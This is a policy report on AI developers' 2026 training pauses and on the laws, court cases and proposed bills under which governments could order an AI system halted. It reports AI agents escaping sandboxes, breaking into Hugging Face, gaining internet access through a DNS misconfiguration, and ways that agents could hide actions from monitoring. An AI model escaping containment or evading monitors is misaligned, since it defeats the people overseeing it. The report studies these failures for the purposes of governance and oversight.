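Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks, it had stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards, as did other research and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

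The slowdown was expensive. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed just to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by whatever it monitored. OpenAI accepted these costs voluntarily, although it had an obvious interest in preventing another break-in.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, but some training and testing met them and continued. Eleven days later, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra jobs to move to more secure systems.

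OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a developer reaching its own red line, and it led to a delay of weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company began rolling it out two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would reserve the full abilities for a small group of testers.

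The release did not necessarily break the framework. OpenAI had promised sufficient safeguards at the Critical level, which is weaker than promising never to build or sell such a model. It had also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before release, but that request would not give them the power to block it.

OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, as models approached or reached its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There are good reasons to update rules written before the systems existed, but a threshold restrains a company less if the company revises the rules just as its models reach it.

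### The September pause and the model OpenAI held back

The September pause was shorter but more extensive. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

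OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The pause also covered internal use and lasted eleven days. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The public learned about the restart on 23 October.

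During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and, in some tests, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut its training systems off from the internet and resumed training.

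The pause therefore allowed useful repairs, and it shows that OpenAI can stop its most important work quickly. But the company had already spent much of the summer strengthening the same defences, and a model still got through them in September. OpenAI's tests then found further ways out. The company says agents could not trivially use any of the routes to the internet that the tests found while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker assurance than saying that no route exists.

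OpenAI also cancelled a planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI cited the model in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

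This decision is probably better evidence of restraint than the training pauses. OpenAI had a finished product to sell and withheld it because of how it behaved in tests, before it had caused a public disaster. But the company still had the model, as it would after withholding any release.

Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The pause was partial, so other training could continue. Anthropic paused because it saw a reason to, even though it had dropped the February pledge.

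### Who could check

The public learns about these pauses mainly from the companies that carried them out, because customers can't see whether a training run has stopped.

The closest thing to an outside check was a pilot review at OpenAI by two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, and the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that they worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from that summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose any details it removed.

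The two researchers studied OpenAI's monitoring rather than a pause, but their findings matter for any promise to stop suspicious activity, because a rule to pause within 30 minutes of an alarm has no effect on activity that cannot raise one. They found a way for AI agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. They estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

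OpenAI was expanding the system during the pilot. It says it has since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the patches. Their visit ended more than a month before the September pause, so they could not use it to confirm what stopped then or whether the repairs justified restarting.

Under its policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. It must also seek an external review when a risk report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk reports and can report violations anonymously. These measures could expose a broken promise, but neither the reviewers nor the employees can order a halt.

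### Why stopping alone is hard

To make Anthropic's argument about its rivals precise, suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to halt or continue developing a dangerous system. The numbers show how good the result is for each company.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

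A does better by continuing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B halts, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both halted. This can happen even if neither company is reckless, because each can sincerely want a joint halt and still do worse by halting first.

Now suppose a government is certain to impose a penalty of 2 on any company that continues. If its rival halts, a company now gets 2 from continuing and 3 from halting. If its rival continues, it gets minus 1 from continuing and 0 from halting. Halting is better in both cases, so both companies halt. Any certain penalty above 1 has this effect, because without a penalty, continuing is better than halting by 1 in each case.

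The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If the companies care about their average result, a penalty of 5 with a one-in-ten chance of detection counts as only 0.5, and both continue. The chance of detection would have to exceed one in five for them to stop. Secret training runs are therefore a problem even for a government willing to impose heavy fines.

A penalty on A alone makes A halt, but B still does better by continuing. A gets 0 and B gets 4, so A is worse off than if nobody had intervened, and a dangerous system is still being developed. The June order was a mild version of this, because it took Anthropic's best models offline while competing models stayed on the market.

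On these numbers, OpenAI should never have paused voluntarily. But continuing can also hurt the company that does it. Another break-in could bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and a company that expects to lose more than 1 from these has reason to halt whatever its rival does. An eleven-day pause also gives up far less ground than one with no end date. The pauses of 2026 are thus good evidence that a developer will stop briefly to fix a fault that threatens its own business, but much weaker evidence that it would give up a lead for months because its model was dangerous to everyone else.

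Companies can also make their promises depend on each other. If A and B each credibly commit to halt for as long as the other does, neither can get ahead by continuing alone, and they are left to choose between payoffs of 3 each if both halt and 1 each if both continue. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has roughly this form. Such promises can work only if each company can tell whether the other has stopped.

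### Attempts to slow down together

In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Perez lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind among the signatories. A capacity to slow down is easier to support than an immediate pause, but the signatures show that people inside rival companies see the same problem.

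Amodei went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that developers coordinate checkpoints as their models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. This is a sensible response to the two-company problem, since evaluators could give each company evidence about the other, and with shared checkpoints no company would have to stop first. Perez rightly objects that neither measure settles who may stop a system already in operation, or how, though a slower pace would leave more time to work that out.

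Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. The METR and Redwood pilot ended a month before the promise, though its results appeared in October, so it doesn't count as follow-through. Its terms give some idea of what OpenAI would have to change, and both groups said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

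Companies also have a reason to limit evaluators' access. Reuters reported in October that companies worried evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. Yet a rival needs some information, such as whether a training run has stopped, before it can safely stop too. If the companies trusted an evaluator, it could perhaps report only that and keep the rest confidential.

OpenAI's procedures have become stricter since September. In November, it said that it reviews a model's safety before moving it from research to internal use and again before release, and that it trains frontier models without live internet access. It calls this pacing, too. But these are OpenAI's decisions about its own models, and they give competitors no assurance that it would join a common halt.

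The White House produced a broader agreement on 29 September. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary accord between President Trump and leading technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, so it adds no certain penalty in the example, and a company that expected to gain from continuing alone would still expect to gain. The auditors might change that if they could tell rival companies, as well as the board that hired them, whether a promised halt had taken place.

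## Which laws in force let a government order a halt?

The only accord in place is voluntary, so a government would have to rely on its laws to stop a developer that refused to halt. Perez points out that Congress has never passed a statute on halting AI systems. American officials must therefore adapt laws written for other purposes, as they did with export controls in June.

| Federal power | Whom it binds | How fast | Does it reach training and internal use? |
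|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Companies able to fill defence orders | Days, or hours in some emergencies | It can redirect capacity, but it has no express power to stop either |
| Emergency economic powers | Anyone under US jurisdiction, if foreign property interests are involved | At once, after the president declares an emergency | Only with a foreign connection |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Federal agencies and their contractors | At once in urgent cases | No |
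| Wartime control of communications | Owners of communications facilities | At once, after a proclamation | It can cut outside connections, but work inside a data centre could continue |
| Court injunction | The defendant and those acting with it | Hours or days | Yes, if the plaintiff has a valid legal claim |

### Compelling a company to supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before its other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. Congress grants most of these powers for a few years at a time, so they can lapse.

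Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth warned Anthropic that the Pentagon might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without those restrictions.

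The Act lets the government compel a company to supply its product, but it has no provision for ordering a company to stop an activity because it is dangerous. A company that obeys a supply order delivers more of its product, which in this case would have been a model with fewer limits on its use.

The government could try to use the allocation power to get the same result, assigning a developer's chips to military work so that none remained for a training run. But the president would have to show that this promoted national defence, and the Act limits his control over the general civilian market to scarce materials that are essential to defence. If the government only wanted the chips idle, the company would have a strong case in court. The criminal penalty for wilful disobedience is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the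 prison term would presumably worry its executives.

The Act may be more useful for identifying systems that might need to be stopped. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under its information-gathering provisions that required reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a later president could require such reports again if the provisions are still in force.

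### Seizure without Congress

A president might also send officials to take over a data centre. The leading case on such seizures is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, with a steelworkers' strike hours away, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman feared that a stoppage would leave American troops in Korea short of weapons. No statute authorised the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three.

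Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has since become more influential. He thought the president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised his action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when he acted against Congress's will. Several justices put Truman in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a similar seizure power and decided against it.

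A president who seized a data centre today would probably fall into Jackson's uncertain middle category, because Congress has neither granted nor refused a power to halt AI. Members have introduced bills to grant one. If Congress voted them down, a court might count the vote against a president who acted anyway.

*Youngstown* offers less protection against a brief seizure. The government held the mills for almost all of the eight weeks before the ruling. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, also thought that a president had extensive authority in a grave emergency if Congress had laid down no procedure for it. A president who believed that a system was about to escape could impose a halt before defending it in court, and the halt might have achieved its purpose by the time he lost. Keeping a company closed for years would be much harder.

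### Sanctions and communications

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 comes closer to letting the US government order a halt. After declaring a national emergency, the president can block transactions and prohibit the use of property, and wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. But the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property.

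These conditions suit action against foreign suppliers. In 2024, the Commerce Department used rules based on the Act to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or updating the copies they already had. It could probably ban a Chinese developer's online model in the same way. The Act is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a dangerous model in Texas for its own use. Government lawyers could point to the company's foreign shareholders or customers as the foreign interest, but they would still have to explain why the threat came from abroad. That would be easier if foreign spies had stolen the weights or an escaped agent was running on servers overseas.

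Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president more physical control. Once he proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he can close any facility for wire communication, have its equipment removed or put a government department in charge of it. A separate provision on radio also covers other national emergencies.

Congress had telephone and telegraph networks in mind, but its definition of wire communication probably covers internet cables too. The president could therefore cut a data centre's connections, which would end customers' access and might contain an agent that had not yet spread. Training could continue inside the building, because the chips exchange data over the data centre's own cables. The government might argue that those cables are also wire communication facilities, but that would stretch a communications law a long way. The government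 would also need to connect the model to a threat of war, which is hard if the only danger is an American company's own mistake.

### Going to court

Only an injunction, of the powers in the table, can clearly reach training, internal use and the weights. A judge can order a defendant to stop almost any kind of unlawful conduct, and can fine or jail people who disobey. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for up to 14 more days. To get a preliminary injunction, which can last longer, the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that fairness and the public interest favour granting one.

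The plaintiff first needs a legal claim, because a judge cannot halt a system merely for being dangerous. No federal statute makes it illegal to train a dangerous model. If an agent attacked someone's computers, the victim could sue, but a halt is most valuable before anyone is harmed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) perhaps has the strongest existing authority to order a halt. It can act against unfair business practices that are likely to cause consumers substantial injury, even before the injury happens, and it has already made companies destroy AI models. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed to delete facial recognition models built from its users' photos after the commission accused it of deceiving them. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. Both companies settled, but a frontier developer would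 have far more to lose and would probably fight. It could argue that a model used only by its own researchers does not injure consumers.

A developer could also invoke free speech, especially if the government wanted to stop it from publishing weights. In 1979, a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. An injunction against publishing weights would likewise serve no purpose once someone else posted a copy.

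Courts can also act against a running system whose operators are unknown or out of reach. In 2010 a judge in Virginia ordered the disconnection of 277 internet domains that criminals were using to control a network of hijacked computers. Microsoft had asked for the order in secret so the criminals would have no warning. In 2021 a court in Texas let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned servers without telling the owners first. The government could seek similar orders against an escaped AI agent, though only for machines and companies within the courts' jurisdiction.

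### What the Pentagon could and could not do to Anthropic

The courts have tested the government's procurement powers against a frontier developer more thoroughly than any of its other powers. After Anthropic kept its two restrictions, Trump and Hegseth responded on social media on 27 February. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

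A government can stop being a customer very quickly. After Trump's post, the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon depended on Claude more heavily and gave itself six months to stop using it, even though the government had called Anthropic a danger.

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic came closest to halting the company's own work. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and also sells cloud services to the Pentagon. If Amazon and other cloud companies in the same position had obeyed, Anthropic might have lost many of the machines on which it trains and runs its models. But the government conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for this part of his order, so the ban was unlawful.

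In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes. Both let it exclude a supplier whose products might compromise sensitive systems. The older statute, section 3252, concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while section 4713, from a 2018 law, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic had to challenge their use in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

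Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the section 3252 designation on 27 August. She found that an open disagreement about contract terms was nothing like sabotage, that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that it should have given the company notice and a chance to respond. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, sided with the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical military supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

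The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation 2–1.

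Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter under section 4713. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that he distinguished section 3252, whose wording more clearly implies hostile intent, so the two rulings do not conflict on that point. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions the government disliked.

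Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor, according to the Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

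For now, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic under section 4713, but the exclusion covers only work under a federal contract. Anthropic can still train models, use them internally and sell them to everyone else. Its valuation reportedly rose above $900 billion after the designation, so losing Pentagon business did not come close to forcing it to stop.

The two courts also disagreed about when the government must give a company a hearing. Judge Lin said Anthropic should have had one before the government acted, because the government had shown no urgency. The D.C. Circuit thought a hearing afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly. The courts might agree in a real emergency, since Judge Lin accepted that urgent circumstances can justify acting first. Her reasoning would be more of a problem for a government that appeared to be punishing a company, and officials' talk of an "attitude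 fix" during the June shutdown could be used as evidence of that.

One of the Pentagon's stated fears in the dispute was that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Judge Lin found this fear groundless because the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. If Anthropic were ordered to switch off every copy, the Pentagon would therefore have to remove those copies itself. National Law Review adds that the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could let the government treat a supplier as a risk merely because it can cut off access. If so, a developer could lose a military contract for building a reliable off switch into its product.

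### The executive order and the Super Intelligence Force

Executive Order 14,409, which set up the voluntary reviews of frontier models in June, allows up to 30 days for each review, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order does not name anyone who may halt a deployment. According to Perez, its only firm provision on stopping anyone is in section 4, which tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution comes after the damage is done.

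The disclaimer limits only what the order itself authorises. A president cannot give himself new powers over companies by signing an order, but he keeps the powers that statutes already give him. Ten days later the government used one of those statutes against Anthropic.

In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will reach out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. It has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will also consider how the government could use existing authorities to respond better to AI incidents. Eastern Eye's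 *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. Neither STL.News nor Eastern Eye mentions any power to stop a system.

Some of the task force's leaders have useful powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, which can take companies to court. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, negotiated with Anthropic and called the company an unacceptable national security threat in a memorandum he wrote. The task force might help such officials act together more quickly, but they would still need authority from one of the laws already described.

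### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

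California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. The state could therefore seek a fine if a developer's framework promised a pause and the developer didn't pause. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar reporting duties, with a 72-hour deadline for safety incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits. Reports and audits could supply the evidence for a halt, but neither the officials who receive them nor the auditors can order one. California came closest to legislating for shutdowns in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

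State attorneys general can still ask a court for an injunction under general consumer protection or public nuisance laws. They would have much the same difficulty as the federal government proving that a developer was breaking the law when its model had not yet hurt anyone.

### The European Union's power to recall a model

The EU has the clearest legal power to take a frontier model off the market. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

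Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when it cannot tell from a company's documents whether the company is complying, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing a warning. The Commission can appoint outside experts and has a legal right to demand access to the model, including its source code, whereas the American review is voluntary.

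Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not expressly require this for a recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", but a company would surely challenge a recall based on weaker evidence.

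Article 93 provides for requests, which Article 101 backs with fines. A company that ignores a request, or refuses access for an evaluation, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company that expected a dangerous model to earn it several billion might prefer to pay. It could also withdraw the model from Europe and carry on elsewhere.

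The procedure is also slow. Before it requests access or a recall, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and it must hear the company's side before imposing a fine. These steps protect companies from the Commission's mistakes, and Anthropic would have welcomed similar steps in June. They suit a danger that develops over months, but an agent can attack another company within hours. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model under Article 93.

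The Act is weakest on models that a company never puts on the European market, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term means planned trials outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents were undergoing an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so the exclusion would probably have covered that test until the agents escaped, and arguably afterwards too.

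The rules on general-purpose models also mostly exclude purely internal use. According to the Act's preamble, they can still apply if a company's use of its own model is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights. A developer that relied on an unreleased model to run its customer service might therefore be covered, but one that used the model only to design its successor could argue that no customer depended on it.

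The Commission has more influence over development once a company sells a model in Europe. Its guidelines treat the model's life as starting with the main training run, so the provider's duties to assess and reduce risk can cover the period before release. Companies therefore have a reason to take care while training any model they hope to sell to Europeans. But the Commission has no power to end a training run in California for a model that the company intends to keep to itself.

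### Britain, South Korea and China

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot order a halt. Ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatened serious damage to human welfare and existing law might not be enough. The regulations can ban activities and requisition or destroy property, so ministers could use them to close a data centre. They lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers did not use these powers even in the Covid pandemic. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but emergency regulations would not apply to the computers it uses in other countries.

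South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, as Perez notes. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry investigate companies and order them to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would not deter a frontier developer.

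China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, which leaves much the same gap as the European Act. China's cybersecurity law also allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a region during a major security incident. But the Chinese government depends less on a precise legal basis than Western governments do, and a Chinese company would have little hope of overturning an official order in court.

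### Forty instruments

Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments suggests that these gaps are typical, since only seven of the instruments contain binding requirements about stopping. Even a binding requirement may not give the authorities power to order a halt. The EU's AI Act, for instance, will require high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or something similar so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them, but this requirement doesn't settle who can make those people do so.

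Lawmakers have long required machines to be stoppable. Perez notes that in 1893 Congress made interstate railways fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. The engineer was on the train and had every reason to use them. A developer's engineers may also be able to stop a model, but their employer may order them to keep it running, and most of the forty instruments give no outsider the authority to overrule that order.

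## What would the proposed shutdown laws change?

Two bills in Congress and a plan from California would let an official order a developer to halt a system because it is dangerous, a power that American law lacks. As of early December 2026, no legislature has passed any of them. They differ in how much has to go wrong before the official can act, and in whether the order can cover a model that the public has never used.

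| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gives the order** | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials |
| **What justifies it** | A listed type of incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control |
| **Does it reach training?** | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
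| **When does it end?** | No set limit | After 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | Once the imminent danger has passed |

### Which companies would need a switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. It covers a company if the company operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or a similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

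These tests would cover the largest developers. They might also cover a company that builds a product on someone else's model, because operating a system that incorporates the model is enough. But they would not cover a well-funded laboratory that has no product yet. A company that released its first model in January would not be covered until the following January, however dangerous the model was.

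Coverage would also shrink as computing gets cheaper. If cloud prices fell by a fifth, the computing used to develop a $120 million model would cost $96 million, and the model would fall below the threshold. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct for this, because the bill requires a review of both definitions within 90 days of becoming law and every year afterwards.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend a suspicious account or pattern of use, and shut the system down entirely. They would also have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it fewer chips, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a service that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital whose records system was built on a model might then keep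 working through a halt.

These measures partly answer the complaint that lawmakers are fixated on a single switch, since the bill allows for partial halts. But the developer would operate nearly all the switches the bill requires. A cloud company that only rents out the machines would have no duty to prepare for a shutdown. If an agent had already disabled the developer's controls, the developer could not carry out the government's order.

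Adam Thierer, a technology policy fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, raised a different concern in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He said companies would do only the legal minimum, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". The bill is open to this criticism because it doesn't require shutdown rehearsals. The department has to check a company's work only after an emergency order, so a broken switch could go undiscovered until it is needed.

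Thierer would prefer that companies compete on safety. That competition has produced some good engineering, including OpenAI's 35-second cut-off for research jobs, but no comparable public rule for withdrawing a commercial model. A legal minimum would therefore probably help, especially if the department's rules required regular tests.

### What has to go wrong first

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber defence arm, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first.

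The bill covers four kinds of incident. In the first, the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other three don't require any harm. The system might interfere with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or conceal an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it. Or it might pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include loosening its own safety restrictions and getting hold of its own weights without permission.

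So if a system were caught resisting a shutdown, the Secretary could order a halt before anyone was hurt. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses). Most early evidence of danger comes from such tests. If a developer found in a test that its new model could sabotage a power grid, the Secretary could not order a halt on that basis alone.

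The exclusion is sensible because developers deliberately test whether their models will cheat or resist, and a good test produces bad behaviour. If every alarming result could bring a shutdown order, companies would have a reason to test less or record less of what they found. But the exclusion also means the government must wait for the same behaviour to appear in ordinary use.

The bill would probably not have supported the June order against Anthropic, so officials would still have needed export law. It mostly covers what a system does against its developer's wishes, but officials were worried about what people might do with Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had got past the model's safeguards in what looks like red-teaming, and nobody reported that the model had pursued a goal of its own.

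An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, where possible tell users what to expect, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance through audits, remote data or inspections. Keeping the weights lets investigators study what went wrong and makes a mistaken order reversible, but the dangerous model could still be stolen or restarted.

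A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This is a clearer route than Anthropic had in June, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions under which the Secretary must lift it. It also provides no compensation for a company that the department shuts down by mistake. Once a model was offline, a company might again have to negotiate its return.

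### Would the bill have covered the July break-in?

The bill's timing suggests that it was not a knee-jerk reaction to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, despite serious concerns reported by Reason. Lieu's office has published a copy with a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after the disclosure, but they had evidently written it with other dangers in mind, which may explain why it fits this incident badly.

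Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two difficulties: the break-in began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

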